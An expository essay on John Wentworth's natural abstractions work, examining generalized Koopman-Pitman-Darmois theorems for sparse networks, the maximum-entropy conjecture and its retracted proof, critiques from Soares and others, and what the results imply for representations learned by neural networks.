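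The last version returns to independent, identically distributed variables and requires only that D be less than the number of variables n. It has no exceptions and holds in both directions. It applies to a sample of fixed size, whereas the classical theorem needs a summary that stays short as the sample grows. For example, if nine smooth coordinates summarize ten independent, identically distributed measurements, the measurements come from an exponential family with at most nine features.

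### From a short summary to a sum

The proof starts from the posterior summary. Anyone who has the D numbers G(x) can compute the posterior P(θ | x) for every θ. But the posterior contains the factor 1/P(x), which mixes all the variables together, because P(x) is an average over θ. Dividing by the posterior at the reference value θ₀ cancels this factor. After taking logarithms and moving the prior to the left, Bayes' rule gives

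ln [P(θ | x) / P(θ₀ | x)] − ln [P(θ) / P(θ₀)] = Σ ln [P(xᵢ | θ) / P(xᵢ | θ₀)].

The right-hand side is a sum because the variables are independent given θ. In a Bayes net it is still a sum, but each term involves a variable and its parents. The proof fails here for the uniform distribution because some of the logarithms are infinite.

The equation holds for every θ, so each side is a list of numbers, one for each value of θ. The left side depends on the data only through the D coordinates of G(x), and the right side is a sum of lists, one for each variable. Wentworth calls an equation of this form, F(G(x)) = Σ fᵢ(x), an additive summary equation, and solves it in a companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*.

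### Why the sum must be linear

Let θ be 1, 2 or 3, with θ₀ = 0 as the reference, so that each list has three entries. A normal reading x with variance 1 contributes θx − θ²/2 to each entry. Raising x slightly moves the list in the direction (1, 2, 3), whatever x was. A Cauchy reading moves the list in a direction that depends on its value:

| Reading | Direction for a normal variable | Direction for a Cauchy variable |
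|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 0.8, 0.6) |
| 1 | (1, 2, 3) | (1, 2, 1.8) |
| 3 | (1, 2, 3) | (−0.2, −0.4, 0.6) |

The three Cauchy directions are independent, meaning that none is a combination of the other two. So if three Cauchy variables have the values 0, 1 and 3, small changes in them can move the list in any direction in three dimensions. A smooth summary with two coordinates can't capture all of these movements, because small changes in two numbers can move the list in at most two independent directions. Changes in three normal variables all move the list along the same line, so one coordinate is enough.

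The general argument uses the same limit. At any data set, small changes in the variables can move the list in at most D independent directions. We choose a data set where the number of independent directions is largest, and a set B of at most D variables whose directions account for all of them. We then hold the variables in B fixed. If the variables are independent, the directions of those in B stay the same while the others vary. The others can't add a new direction, since that would exceed the maximum, so they can move the list only within one fixed space of at most D dimensions.

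As the other variables move from a reference point to their actual values, each one contributes a displacement in that fixed space, and the displacements add, which gives the linear structure. Each displacement has at most D coordinates, which are the features gᵢ(xᵢ). Exponentiating the equation turns the sum into the exponential form. Finally, the frozen variables move from the reference point to their actual values. The argument does not constrain the effect of this move, so the variables in B are the exceptions.

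When D = 1, either all the variables share a single exponential feature of θ, or only one variable carries any information about θ. If X₁ pushes the list in some direction at some value, every other variable must always push along the same line. If any of them does push, the same argument in reverse shows that X₁ must always push along that line too.

In a Bayes net, the direction in which a variable pushes also depends on the values of its neighbours (the variables in its Markov blanket), so holding the directions of B fixed requires freezing the neighbours as well. The argument then doesn't cover the terms of the sum that involve a frozen variable, which are the terms for the frozen variables and their children. In a chain, for example, freezing X₅ means also freezing X₄ and X₆, so the exceptions are the terms for X₄, X₅, X₆ and X₇.

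For identical variables, the argument leaves no exceptions. If D + 1 different readings had independent directions, D + 1 of the variables could take those readings at the same time, which is impossible. All possible directions therefore lie in one space of at most D dimensions. Wentworth's own proof instead starts with a variable that is not an exception, which must exist because D is less than n. He swaps that variable with an exception, which by symmetry leaves the joint distribution unchanged, and averages out all the other variables to show that the exception has the same exponential form.

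### One Cauchy measurement among a thousand variables

Suppose that X₁ is a Cauchy measurement of θ, which can be any real number, and that 999 other variables do not depend on θ. The value of X₁ is a one-number sufficient statistic, so D = 1 and the theorem allows one exception, which is X₁.

An exception can provide evidence about θ that no exponential feature could. For a normal measurement with variance 1, a reading of 10 favours θ = 1 over θ = 0 by about 13,000 to 1, and a reading of 20 favours it by about 300 million to 1. For the Cauchy measurement, the ratios are 1.23 to 1 and 1.11 to 1, so the larger reading is weaker evidence. How a Cauchy reading bears on θ changes with its value, and no fixed list of features can capture this for every θ. The summary can still be short because it can include one such reading in full. If all 1,000 variables were Cauchy measurements of θ, a smooth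 summary would need 1,000 coordinates.

The other 999 variables satisfy the exponential form, but only because their features are zero. Their own distributions can have any shape, even Cauchy, since the factor P(xᵢ | θ₀) is unrestricted. The theorem limits how a variable may depend on the target θ, so a variable that doesn't depend on θ has the exponential form automatically. "Most variables have exponential form" can therefore be true even when the exceptions contain all the information about θ.

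### How many exceptions a network allows

Wentworth shows that if no Markov blanket in a Bayes net contains more than k variables, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. He illustrates this with a circuit of NAND logic gates. Each gate has two inputs, its output goes to two other gates, and each of those has one further input, so k = 6. With D = 2, the bound is 72. The circuit illustrates only the wiring, since real gates have two states and the theorem needs continuous variables.

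The bound is slightly too low in the worst case. Consider a tree in which one variable has six children and each child has five children of its own. Every blanket has at most six members, but freezing the top variable and its blanket makes 1 + 6 + 30 = 37 variables exceptions, one more than 6². The correct general limit is (k² + 1)D, which is 74 for k = 6 and D = 2. With k = 0, it gives the limit of D exceptions for independent variables. The NAND circuit has far fewer exceptions because many of the neighbourhoods overlap. A direct count gives at most 15 for each chosen gate, or 30 when D = 2.

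These numbers matter only relative to the size of the system. 74 exceptions are less than 0.01% of a million variables, but they could be 74% of a hundred, in which case the theorem would guarantee little.

A single hub can also make the theorem vacuous. Suppose the room temperature is a variable in the net and directly affects every part of a machine. It then belongs to every part's Markov blanket, and its children are all the parts of the machine, so even one exception spreads to all the variables. Treating the temperature as part of θ removes the hub, but the summary must then also contain all the information the machine carries about the temperature.

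The summary's length can grow with the system. A reader asked about summaries whose length grows with the logarithm of the amount of data, and Wentworth answered that the theorem applies to each size separately. In his example, someone measures parts of a car, such as the wheels, axle, gears and engine, and occasionally a measurement gives a new kind of information that requires another coordinate. If such measurements become rarer, D shrinks relative to n, and so does the share of possible exceptions.

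### The gap between D and 2D

The independent version holds in only one direction. A D-dimensional summary implies the exponential form with at most D exceptions, but that form guarantees only a summary with up to 2D coordinates, up to D for the sum of the features and up to D for the exceptions themselves. The sum alone isn't sufficient because it leaves out the exceptions. One reader found it annoying that the theorem doesn't show what the original D-dimensional statistic looked like.

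The factor of two makes little difference for large systems, but we can remove it when the variables are independent. If we add a single Cauchy measurement to the hundred thermometers, the Cauchy reading and the weighted sum of the thermometer readings form a two-number summary, with one exception and one feature. *The Additive Summary Equation* asserts that we can always choose the exceptions and features so that together they number at most D. Wentworth leaves the proof as an exercise.

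Richard Rado's theorem about choosing independent vectors gives the result directly. Suppose that n variables never give more than D independent directions, whatever value each one takes. Then there is a set B of variables whose size, plus the number of dimensions that all the remaining variables span together, is at most D. Taking B as the exceptions gives a summary with at most D coordinates. So for independent variables, a short smooth summary exists exactly when the distribution has this tighter form.

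This equivalence does not hold as cleanly for networks. A summary built from the exponential form has to include the exceptions' neighbourhoods as well as the exceptions, so it may be many times longer than D. Wentworth also lists a more basic gap in the converse. Even when small changes in the data never move the list in more than D independent directions, the short summaries that exist around each point may not combine into a single one for the whole space.

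### What the 2023 formalization settled

In *Natural Abstractions*, Chan, Lang and Jenner published what they called an almost formal version of gKPD, and Lang wrote the full proof in a separate document. They start from a probability that is a product of factors, each involving θ and a small set of neighbouring variables. This covers Bayes nets, where each factor contains a variable and its parents, and Markov random fields, which have links without arrows and whose factors come from the Hammersley–Clifford theorem. Wentworth had not written down this case, but Chan, Lang and Jenner considered it an easy consequence of his strategy.

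A sheet of material gives a natural example of a Markov random field. Divide the sheet into a grid, let xᵢ be the height of cell i, and let the stiffness θ control how strongly neighbouring cells pull each other level. If each link contributes a factor exp(−θ(xᵢ − xⱼ)²/2), and the other factors don't depend on θ, then the total squared difference across all the links summarizes in one number what the heights reveal about the stiffness, however large the sheet is.

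The authors described the proof as careful, with "only some regularity conditions to be further clarified". The examples above show that those conditions must require the set of possible data to be the same for every θ, which excludes the uniform distribution, and must stop the summary from packing several variables into one coordinate. For Markov random fields, the conditions of the Hammersley–Clifford theorem apply as well. These requirements don't undermine the core argument about directions, so gKPD is in a much better state than the resampling claims.

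The theorem's extension to approximate summaries is less secure. Wentworth called the methods of the proof "smooth" and expected small violations of the assumptions to cause only small violations of the conclusion. He gave no error bound, and the proof doesn't supply one, because it works with slopes of the log density. A ripple of height 0.001 in the log density changes the density by only about 0.1%. But if the ripple repeats a million times per unit of length, it changes the slope by thousands, which can create new directions everywhere. The rippled density is still close to the original exponential form, so Wentworth's expectation may well be right, but proving it would take a different argument.

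### Earlier extensions in statistics

Statisticians had extended the classical theorem in several of the same directions decades earlier. Wentworth noted that his version for identical variables is strictly stronger than the original because it applies to a finite sample, but Hipp's 1974 theorem already covered any fixed sample of two or more draws when the summary is a single number. Hipp's theorem also placed a weaker condition on the summary, which had to be only locally Lipschitz.

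The additive summary equation has a forerunner too. Denny (1970), in *Cauchy's Equation and Sufficient Statistics on Arcwise Connected Spaces*, studied the equation

g(x₁) + g(x₂) = h(f(x₁, x₂)),

in which a single number f(x₁, x₂) determines a sum. Denny showed that a theorem about this equation is equivalent to one that characterizes exponential families with one parameter by means of a one-number sufficient statistic. Wentworth's equation allows many coordinates, a different function for each variable, and terms that share variables. The shared terms are what carry the theorem from independent data to networks.

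The exponential form depends on the regularity conditions. According to *A note on sufficient statistics and the exponential family* (1971), Pitman and Koopman assumed densities differentiable in both the data and the parameter. Wentworth's argument about directions needs derivatives only in the data. Denny (1969) proved in *Note on a Theorem of Dynkin on the Dimension of Sufficient Statistics* that if the densities are only Lipschitz, a continuous summary can discard more than the order of the observations even when the family is not exponential.

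For example, suppose the density is exp(−|x − θ|)/2, which has a sharp corner at θ, and that θ lies between 0 and 1. All readings above 1 then give the same evidence about θ, so a reading of 3 or 50 can be replaced with 1, and any negative reading with 0. This discards information, but it doesn't reduce the number of coordinates, since ten readings between 0 and 1 still need ten numbers. A summary can therefore lose a lot of detail without being short in the sense that gKPD requires.

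*Transformation Groups and Sufficient Statistics* (Pfanzagl, 1972) considers families of distributions that shift or rescale one fixed shape. It shows that, under regularity conditions, only two kinds have a continuous one-number sufficient statistic that shifts or rescales along with the data. Up to a transformation of the data, such as taking logarithms, these are normal distributions with an unknown mean and gamma distributions (which often describe waiting times) with an unknown scale. Cauchy distributions belong to neither kind, so neither the average nor the median is a sufficient summary of two or more Cauchy measurements.

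Wentworth's theorems exclude discrete data, but earlier papers extended the Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem to such data. Jeffreys (1960), in *An extension of the Pitman–Koopman Theorem*, allowed the data, the parameter or both to be discrete, but still had to assume that certain equations have a solution. Denny (1972), in *Sufficient Statistics and Discrete Exponential Families*, didn't count a statistic's coordinates, because a single whole number can encode any list of discrete values. Denny's result applies to families on a countable set of outcomes, each possible under every distribution in the family. If such a family isn't exponential, every sufficient statistic for n independent observations must preserve all the data except their order on some infinite set of samples. A similar result for networks would bring gKPD closer to systems made of discrete parts.

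The exponential form also depends on the rule for combining evidence. Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, so their logarithms add, which produces the sum in the proof. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (Gayen and Kumar, 2022) replaces the usual likelihood with alternatives that statisticians use to limit the influence of outliers. The distributions with a fixed number of sufficient statistics are then power-law families, which include the heavy-tailed Student distributions. A learner using one of these alternatives could keep a short summary in cases where a Bayesian would need to keep all the data.

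## The missing step from exponential form to abstractions

gKPD by itself is not about abstractions, so Wentworth wanted a further result, that the details of a system have an exponential form once its abstraction is known. He gave two partial arguments for this in May 2022 and announced a proof later that year, but by March 2023 he had concluded that the proof was wrong.

### Storing an abstraction as features and multipliers

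The conjecture is about maximum-entropy distributions. A maximum-entropy distribution has the highest entropy of all distributions that satisfy some constraints, so using it adds as few assumptions as possible beyond those constraints. Suppose we know only that a die's average roll is 2.5. The maximum-entropy distribution then gives faces 1 to 6 probabilities of 35%, 24%, 17%, 11%, 8% and 5%. Each face is 0.69 times as likely as the one before it, so one feature (the number rolled) and one multiplier (ln 0.69, or −0.371) determine all six probabilities.

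Maximizing entropy under constraints that fix the averages of some features gives an exponential family with those features. The main physical example in Wentworth (2023), *Why Are Maximum Entropy Distributions So Ubiquitous?*, is the Boltzmann distribution, which describes systems in thermal equilibrium. Its feature is the energy, and its multiplier depends only on the temperature.

In *Maxent and Abstractions*, his May 2022 post, Wentworth conjectured that most real abstractions work in the same way. If H is the abstraction and x₁, …, xₙ are the details, linked in a Bayes net, then

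P(x | H) = P(x) · exp(λ(H) · Σ fᵢ(xᵢ, parents of xᵢ)) / Z(H).

The abstraction affects the details only through the multipliers λ(H), and each feature is a sum of local terms.

This would save a lot of storage. For a chair made of 100 patches of wood with ten possible states each, a full table of the joint distribution has 10¹⁰⁰ entries for each value of the abstraction. If each patch has two parents, one feature needs only 100 local tables of 1,000 entries, and the same tables work for every value of the abstraction. Calculating with the distribution can still be slow, because Z(H) is a sum over all 10¹⁰⁰ states.

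Wentworth was puzzled that the useful constraints are always on averages, since one can imagine many other kinds. In the AXRP interview he said that the classical theorem draws attention to this puzzle without solving it.

### The argument from the telephone theorem

Let X be the original message and Mₙ the nth layer of a Markov chain. Wentworth's first argument begins with the fact that P(X | Mₙ₊₁) is an average of P(X | Mₙ) over the possible values of Mₙ. The entropy of an average of distributions is at least the average of their entropies, so uncertainty about X never falls along the chain.

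Some quantities may survive the averaging. Because averaging is a linear operation, Wentworth expected the conserved quantities to be expected values, E[f(X) | Mₙ]. He then expected the entropy of everything else to rise as far as those conserved averages allow. The limiting posterior would be

P(X | Mₙ) = P(X) · exp(λ(Mₙ) · f(X)) / Z.

The prior P(X) appears because he measured entropy relative to it.

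Wentworth called the argument hand-wavy, though he had checked the result numerically in small systems. He thought the argument's main shortcoming was that information in a chain travels in only one direction. The argument therefore can't show that f is a sum of local terms, and the savings in storage depend on f having that form.

The last step also has a problem. Once the posterior has settled, the expected value of every function of X is conserved. Only the posterior itself satisfies all those constraints, so it trivially has maximum entropy. Commenting on Wentworth's post about maximum entropy, davidad similarly notes that any single distribution is a Boltzmann distribution if one defines the energy as minus the logarithm of the probability. Another commenter replied that the exponential form does restrict a family of distributions. But this is true only if the family shares a short list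 of features, and the telephone argument doesn't limit the length of the list.

The list of features can be infinite even if the surviving summary is a single number. Suppose X is a real number, the first step of the chain adds Cauchy noise to it, and every later step copies the result, m, exactly. The posterior is then proportional to P(x)/(1 + (x − m)²) at every step, and no finite set of features can produce these posteriors for every m.

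### The argument from resampling

Wentworth's second argument uses gKPD. Start a system in state X⁰, resample it for a long time, and call the final state X. Let F be everything that resampling conserves. The argument has three premises:

1. P(X | X⁰) is the original distribution restricted to states with F(X) = F(X⁰).
2. P(X | X⁰) factors over the same sparse Bayes net as the original distribution.
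3. F(X) has far fewer dimensions than X.

Let X⁰ be the target in gKPD and F(X) the short summary. The theorem gives P(X | X⁰) an exponential form, apart from the exception variables, which Wentworth assumed away for convenience. Resampling conserves the sum of the features, so the sum's average given X⁰ must equal its value in X⁰, which determines the multipliers.

Wentworth considered the exceptions an annoyance and was more concerned about approximation. Resampling and the telephone theorem identify matching information in the infinite limit, but he didn't know whether the two still match in realistic systems. He had no efficient way to calculate both in a large system and compare them.

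*Natural Abstractions* describes the sparse net and the low dimension of the conserved information only as hopes. No theorem guarantees the low dimension, and the conserved information isn't low-dimensional for a house with 360 antennas. The sparse net depends on the locality claim, which fails in the example of the two dice and the announcement of their total.

The first premise also conflicts with gKPD. Under this premise, any state whose value of F differs from that of X⁰ has zero probability, so the set of possible states changes with X⁰. gKPD excludes such cases, just as it excludes uniform distributions with an unknown upper limit, because an exponential factor is never zero. In a finite system, the argument therefore fails whenever resampling conserves something. If resampling conserves nothing, the final state doesn't depend on X⁰, and the exponential form holds trivially with no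 features.

Physicists know this mismatch as the difference between fixing a system's energy exactly and fixing only its average. Soares's 2023 review illustrates it with dice. If two dice total exactly 5, each is equally likely to show 1, 2, 3 or 4 and can't show 5 or 6. That distribution is quite unlike the exponential one with an average of 2.5. But if 2,000 dice total exactly 5,000, the probabilities for any one die match the exponential ones to about one part in a thousand.

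The match doesn't extend to all 2,000 dice together. If someone rolls 2,000 independent dice with the exponential probabilities, the total is exactly 5,000 only 0.6% of the time. So the exponential form can describe every small part of a system very well without describing the whole. That might be enough for many uses of abstractions, but gKPD doesn't prove it.

### The announced proof

In *The Plan* (2022), an annual research update written late that year, Wentworth announced "a satisfying proof of the maxent form" for abstractions on Bayes nets. He wrote that every week or two he had an interesting new idea for using it, and he planned to publish the proofs as a paper. His next step was to implement the algorithms that the form implied. He had missed his goal of having efficient algorithms for computing abstractions in simulations by mid-2022.

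In March 2023, Chan, Lang and Jenner reported in *Natural Abstractions* that Wentworth had told them the proof was wrong. He thought there was an 80% chance that the whole statement was false, and he had no further evidence for it in that form. He was also no longer sure how relevant gKPD was to abstractions.

Wentworth's post on maximum entropy, which followed on 5 April 2023, makes a narrower argument about physical systems that change over time. Since chaos eventually leaves an observer knowing only the conserved quantities, the observer's uncertainty should grow to the maximum those quantities allow. Observers with very different starting beliefs would end up with the same Boltzmann distribution.

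Wentworth again left the version for space open. It would require separate regions to become roughly independent once the conserved quantities are known.

The argument also depends on what counts as the approximate state. Wentworth thought the leading digits of a measurement were the natural choice, because instruments can rarely measure later digits without also measuring the leading ones. Jeffrey Heninger, a commenter, offered the gravitational-wave detector LIGO as a counterexample. It measures tiny changes in the difference between the lengths of its two arms, without anyone knowing how many wavelengths of light fit into either arm.

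According to *The Plan 2025 Update* (2025), Wentworth worked mostly on natural latents in 2023 and 2024, then shifted his main focus in 2025 to finding the next step beyond them. He wrote that natural latents were arguably "the only rigorous foothold on the core problem to date", but that they reveal much more about which information matters than about how to represent it. The maximum-entropy form was supposed to settle how to represent it, but that question was still open in 2025.

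### Small targets and small summaries

Soares objects that gKPD assumes most of what needs explaining. The theorem involves a target θ and a summary G of the data's information about θ. In a discussion that Soares later published, Wentworth suggested that the exponential form follows as long as θ is small. Soares replied that the theorem needs G to be small, and that assuming this comes close to assuming the conclusion. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and admitted that he kept forgetting to distinguish the two.

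With 1,000 Cauchy measurements, the gap is between one number for the target and 1,000 for an exact smooth summary.

The resampling argument avoids the gap because its summary, F(X), always equals F(X⁰), the only part of the target that matters. If one is small, so is the other. But this exact equality violates gKPD's condition on possible states. If the relation is noisy, as when someone estimates a gear's rotation from a few of its atoms, a small target no longer guarantees a small summary.

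Soares later described the theorem's interesting results as a relatively shallow consequence of an overly strong assumption. I think this gives the mathematics too little credit, since it isn't obvious that a short summary should force most of a network to share one set of features. But it is a fair criticism of how Wentworth used the theorem. Soares wanted to know why the world so often allows short summaries that are also easy to compute, and gKPD doesn't explain that.

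### Short summaries without independence

*KPD is a weak obstruction* challenges the theorem by arguing that an agent can have short summaries without exponential families. Its first proposal, for data whose order doesn't matter, is that the agent keep a few running totals, such as the number of readings, their sum and the sum of their squares. The agent updates the totals with each new reading, then discards the reading. According to the post, this seems to work for any family of models.

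It doesn't work for independent Cauchy measurements, since samples with the same three totals can favour different centres. Adding sums of cubes and higher powers would eventually preserve everything, but n readings need n such sums. If we assume that a few are enough, we are again assuming that a short summary exists.

The post's second proposal is more successful. It replaces entropy with other measures of how far one distribution is from another. Fixing the averages of some features then gives distributions of the form q(x) · g(λ · T(x)), where g need not be an exponential. T(x) is still a sufficient statistic for λ, but the variables are no longer independent.

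A simple example of the same idea is a set of n readings with joint density proportional to

1 / (1 + Σ(xᵢ − θ)²)^((n+1)/2).

Each reading on its own has a Cauchy distribution centred on θ. But the joint density depends on the data only through the sum of the readings and the sum of their squares, so two numbers summarize any number of readings. This is possible because the readings are dependent, like measurements from a single instrument whose unknown noise level affects them all.

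The classical theorem doesn't apply to this example because the readings aren't independent, and gKPD doesn't apply usefully because every reading interacts with every other. The example therefore contradicts neither theorem, but it shows how much they depend on independence or sparse connections.

A commenter asked which real systems should have these wider distributions. The post's author replied that power laws are common in nature but exponential families don't allow them, and that many data sets have symmetries weaker than independence. These are reasons to want a wider class of distributions, but they don't establish when to use this one.

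### Summaries that are nearly sufficient

Cook (2020) reports in *Sufficient statistic paradox* that the statistician Persi Diaconis saw a kind of paradox in the classical theorem, because modern statistics uses much richer classes of distributions than the exponential families. Part of the answer is that a short summary can be very good without being exactly sufficient.

For Cauchy measurements, the maximum-likelihood estimate is the centre that makes the observed readings most probable. Its error has a standard deviation of about √(2/n), or 0.045 for 1,000 readings. With that many readings, the posterior is close to a normal distribution centred on the estimate with this standard deviation, so someone who knows only n and the estimate can reconstruct most of the posterior. By a classical formula, replacing the data with the estimate loses about as much information as discarding 2.5 readings,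 however many there are.

Wentworth expected approximate summaries to imply approximately exponential distributions. In this example, one number is nearly sufficient, but the readings don't have even roughly an exponential form with one feature. Small changes in readings of 0, 1 and 3 move the logarithms of the relative likelihoods in three independent directions, and a single feature allows only one. All the readings have the same distribution, so the failure isn't limited to a few exceptions.

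The claim does hold locally. Suppose the true centre is θ* and we consider only centres at a distance of h/√n from it, where h stays moderate as n grows. The logarithm of the likelihood of such a centre, relative to that of θ*, is approximately

(h/√n) · Σ s(xᵢ) − h²/4, where s(x) = 2(x − θ*) / (1 + (x − θ*)²).

This is an exponential form with the single feature s. Statisticians call the result local asymptotic normality, and a version of it holds for most smooth families of independent data.

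The feature depends on where the centre is. A reading of 10 contributes 0.20 to the sum if θ* is 0, and 1 if θ* is 9. Someone who has kept all the data can estimate the centre roughly from the median, then go through the readings again with the right feature. An agent that discards each reading as it arrives can't do this, so it needs features that work wherever the centre might be.

If the centre θ lies in a known range, a moderate number of features is enough. A polynomial in θ can approximate the logarithm of the Cauchy density, with coefficients that depend on the reading. These coefficients are the features, and the agent adds up each feature over all the readings. For centres between −1 and 1, each extra feature reduces the maximum error by a factor of at least 2.4.

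| Goal | 1,000 readings | 1,000,000 readings |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all the evidence about the centre exactly | 1,000 numbers | 1,000,000 numbers |
| Keep the likelihood of every centre from −1 to 1 to within 1%, up to a common factor | 12 numbers | 20 numbers |
| Estimate the centre, at a cost of about 2.5 readings | 1 number | 1 number |

So the exponential form can still be a good approximation over a limited range, but it may need more features than there are numbers in the shortest good summary. The number of features needed grows with the range and with the number of coordinates in the target. For example, a water bottle's position and orientation take six numbers, and a general polynomial of degree 12 in six variables has 18,563 nonconstant terms. With only 1,000 readings, a summary with one number for each term would be longer than the data.

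## What the theorems constrain in learned representations

Wentworth wanted the theorems for an experiment on neural networks, but the telephone theorem, gKPD and the results on natural latents all start from a probability distribution over the world, not from a network. Applying them to a trained network also requires assuming that training rewards prediction over long distances, that the network learns the summary required for such prediction, and that it stores the summary in a usable form.

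Wentworth hoped to supply such premises with selection theorems, which would prove that systems under some pressure, such as evolution or training, develop a certain property. In 2023 *Natural Abstractions* reported that no selection theorem yet implied any version of the claim that different minds share their abstractions. Another LessWrong post, *Abstractions are not Natural*, similarly argues that the work on gKPD could show that the universe has an objective set of abstractions and still leave open whether minds use them. General relativity, likewise, can be the correct account of gravity even if not every intelligent agent believes it.

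### What good prediction requires

The lemma on posterior summaries does constrain networks a little. Suppose a network computes its forecast of some target from one hidden layer. If the forecast equals the true posterior given the input, the posterior is a function of that layer. An approximate version also holds. If the network's average log loss is within δ bits of the lowest possible, then

I(input; target | layer) ≤ δ.

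The excess loss is the average divergence between the true posterior and the forecast. No forecast based on the layer can bring it below the conditional information, which is the information the input gives about the target beyond what the layer gives. So if a network's excess loss is at most δ bits, its layer lacks at most δ bits of the input's information about the target.

This is true at any finite distance, but it concerns only the target used in training. The slant of someone's handwriting shows in every stroke, so it is redundant information, yet a network that classifies digits can discard it if it doesn't help identify the digits. The inequality also allows the layer to keep any amount of irrelevant detail. A random linear layer that turns 784 pixels into 1,000 numbers almost surely loses no information, so an untrained network can already contain every natural latent of its input.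 The presence of the information alone therefore doesn't show that a network has learned an abstraction.

Language models are trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word), which rewards long-range summaries only weakly. Suppose a summary of the first half of a document takes H bits. If a predictor already makes the best use of the second-half text it has seen, adding the summary can reduce its total prediction loss over the second half by at most H bits. If H is 20 and the second half has 2,000 tokens, the reduction is an average of at most 0.01 bits per token. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025) found a pattern consistent with this. During training, predictions from short contexts quickly came close to their final quality, while predictions from long contexts improved much more slowly.

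Training can also fail to find a small, useful summary. Suppose two blocks of 100 random bits are independent except that the number of ones at ten secret positions is odd in both blocks or even in both. This parity is an exact natural latent of one bit, because the blocks are independent given its value and either block determines it. But there are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and the parity at any other choice is uncorrelated with the right one, so a learner that improves by small steps gets no sign that it is getting closer.

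A comment under *The Plan 2025 Update* cites parity problems of this kind as practically unsolvable for gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. The commenter suspects that networks learn a complicated solution only if it comes in chunks that each reduce the loss. Expected training time is exponential in 1,000 if 1,000 pieces must all be in place before anything works, but only in 50 if the largest indivisible chunk has 50 pieces. A selection theorem for natural latents would need a condition beyond redundancy and mediation to exclude cases like the secret parity.

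### Equal information can be unusable

*Natural Abstractions* illustrates the problem of storage with a one-way permutation. This is a function f that gives every input its own output and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. Since f loses nothing,

I(X; f(X)) = H(X),

which is as much information about X as any variable can carry. Suppose X is a 128-bit description of a scene, and one network stores X while another stores f(X). In the sense of information theory, they have learned the same thing. But recovering X from f(X) by brute force could take 2¹²⁸ attempts, or about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second. Nobody has proved that one-way permutations exist, but cryptographers have many candidates.

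The translation theorem of Wentworth and Lorell has this limitation too, since the function it guarantees may be too hard to compute. The idea that shared abstractions would make AI systems easier to understand depends on translation being easy. Chan, Lang and Jenner concluded that the claim people care about probably can't be stated in information theory alone. They pointed to work on a version of information theory that accounts for computational limits, and thought many results might carry over to it, though perhaps with important changes.

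A network's later layers have to use the information it has learned, which is a good argument against the extreme case where the network scrambles that information. But a form that suits those layers may not suit another network or a human investigator. Suppose a network stores two independent fair bits, A and B, as A together with a bit C that records whether they differ. One nonlinear step recovers B from A and C. Yet B has no correlation with any weighted sum of A and C, so an investigator who fits a linear regression to the network's activity will conclude that B is missing.

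Finding a variable in a network with a linear method therefore shows more than the theorems imply, so failing to find one does not refute them.

Wentworth accepts that this part of the theory is largely missing. *The Plan 2025 Update* divides the work into a territory-first approach, which studies physical systems, and a mind-first approach, which looks for general laws about how patterns in data end up inside trained networks. Most results so far are from the territory-first approach. For the mind-first approach, Wentworth lists several possible tools but writes that none addresses the core problem of how a network represents the structure of its environment.

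### gKPD on images and text

Even as a theorem about data, gKPD implies little for the data that networks commonly learn from. MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has images of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 variables. Suppose that each pixel is independent of the rest of the image once its eight neighbours and the target are known. The general limit on exception variables, (k² + 1)D, is then 65D, where D is the number of coordinates in the summary. This allows up to 780 exceptions when D is 12 and 845 when D is 13, more than the number of pixels, so the bound implies nothing once D exceeds 12. Wentworth's slightly lower limit of k²D gives the same cut-off.

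Neighbourhoods on a grid overlap, so each chosen pixel can exempt at most the block of 25 pixels around it from the exponential form. A direct count therefore raises the cut-off somewhat, to 31 coordinates.

If the target is the digit, which has only ten values, gKPD adds something only when eight or fewer coordinates are enough. With eight, the general limit allows 520 of the 784 pixels to be exceptions. MNIST also violates the theorem's continuity condition, because most background pixels are exactly zero and a probability density can't assign positive probability to a single value.

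With more pixels, the general bound is informative for larger summaries, up to about 15,000 coordinates for a million pixels under the same eight-neighbour assumption. But that assumption becomes less plausible as the pixels get smaller, because the eight pixels around a point then show very little of the edge or texture it belongs to.

Text fails the continuity condition completely, since tokens are discrete. It is still easy to find exponential families in a language model. In a typical model, the last layer computes

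P(next token | context) = exp(u(context) · f(token)) / Z(context),

where u is a vector computed from the context and f is a learned vector for each token. This is an exponential family, with the context in the role of the parameter. But the model has this form because its designers chose it, so it is no evidence that gKPD or the maximum-entropy conjecture applies to language.

### Wentworth's own trials

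*The Plan − 2022 Update* (2022) mentions two small experiments that Wentworth had not written up. He and Jeffery Andrade tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to a fixed rule, and this "basically did not work". He also tried to calculate "local" natural abstractions in a network that generates images, and this "worked quite well".

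The Game of Life is a simulated world, not a learner, so the failure there concerns the step from the theorems to an algorithm. Its cells have only two states, so gKPD does not apply to them. Without a write-up, nobody can tell whether the definition, the method of calculation or the system caused the failure.

Wentworth later explained that the image generator was a small network trained on MNIST, which turns a short list of numbers, its latent vector, into an image. He calculated how each pixel responds to a small change in each latent number, then used a singular value decomposition to find the independent directions in which the image can change. When he chose latent vectors that made two different trained generators produce roughly the same image, these directions were roughly the same for both.

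That agreement reveals little about how the networks work inside. Suppose generator B is generator A with its latent vector re-encoded by a smooth, invertible function φ, so that B(z) = A(φ(z)). By the chain rule, B's table of responses is A's table multiplied by an invertible matrix. Both generators can therefore change the image in the same directions, even if their latent numbers look unrelated. Two generators that have learned the same set of images will agree on this test however they encode them.

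His other check was closer to the theory. If images have natural latents, separate chunks of an image should depend strongly on the same few directions in the latent space and otherwise on different ones. The shared directions correspond to redundant information, and the chunks' independence apart from them corresponds to mediation. Wentworth found the pattern "basically correct", but he gave no error figures and described the work as rough heuristic testing rather than a test of predictions carefully derived from the theory. An earlier attempt with an MNIST classifier, based on a different hypothesis, had told him little because a few images that the network misclassified or barely got right dominated every effect.

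Chan, Lang and Jenner sketched a more direct test on the same images, which is to learn the smallest latent that makes the 784 pixels independent and check whether it amounts to the digit's identity plus the handwriting style. They warned that the calculation might be intractable, and that the latent might be hard to interpret even if it contained only familiar information. Failing to recognize the latent would therefore be ambiguous, for the same reason that a failed linear regression is.

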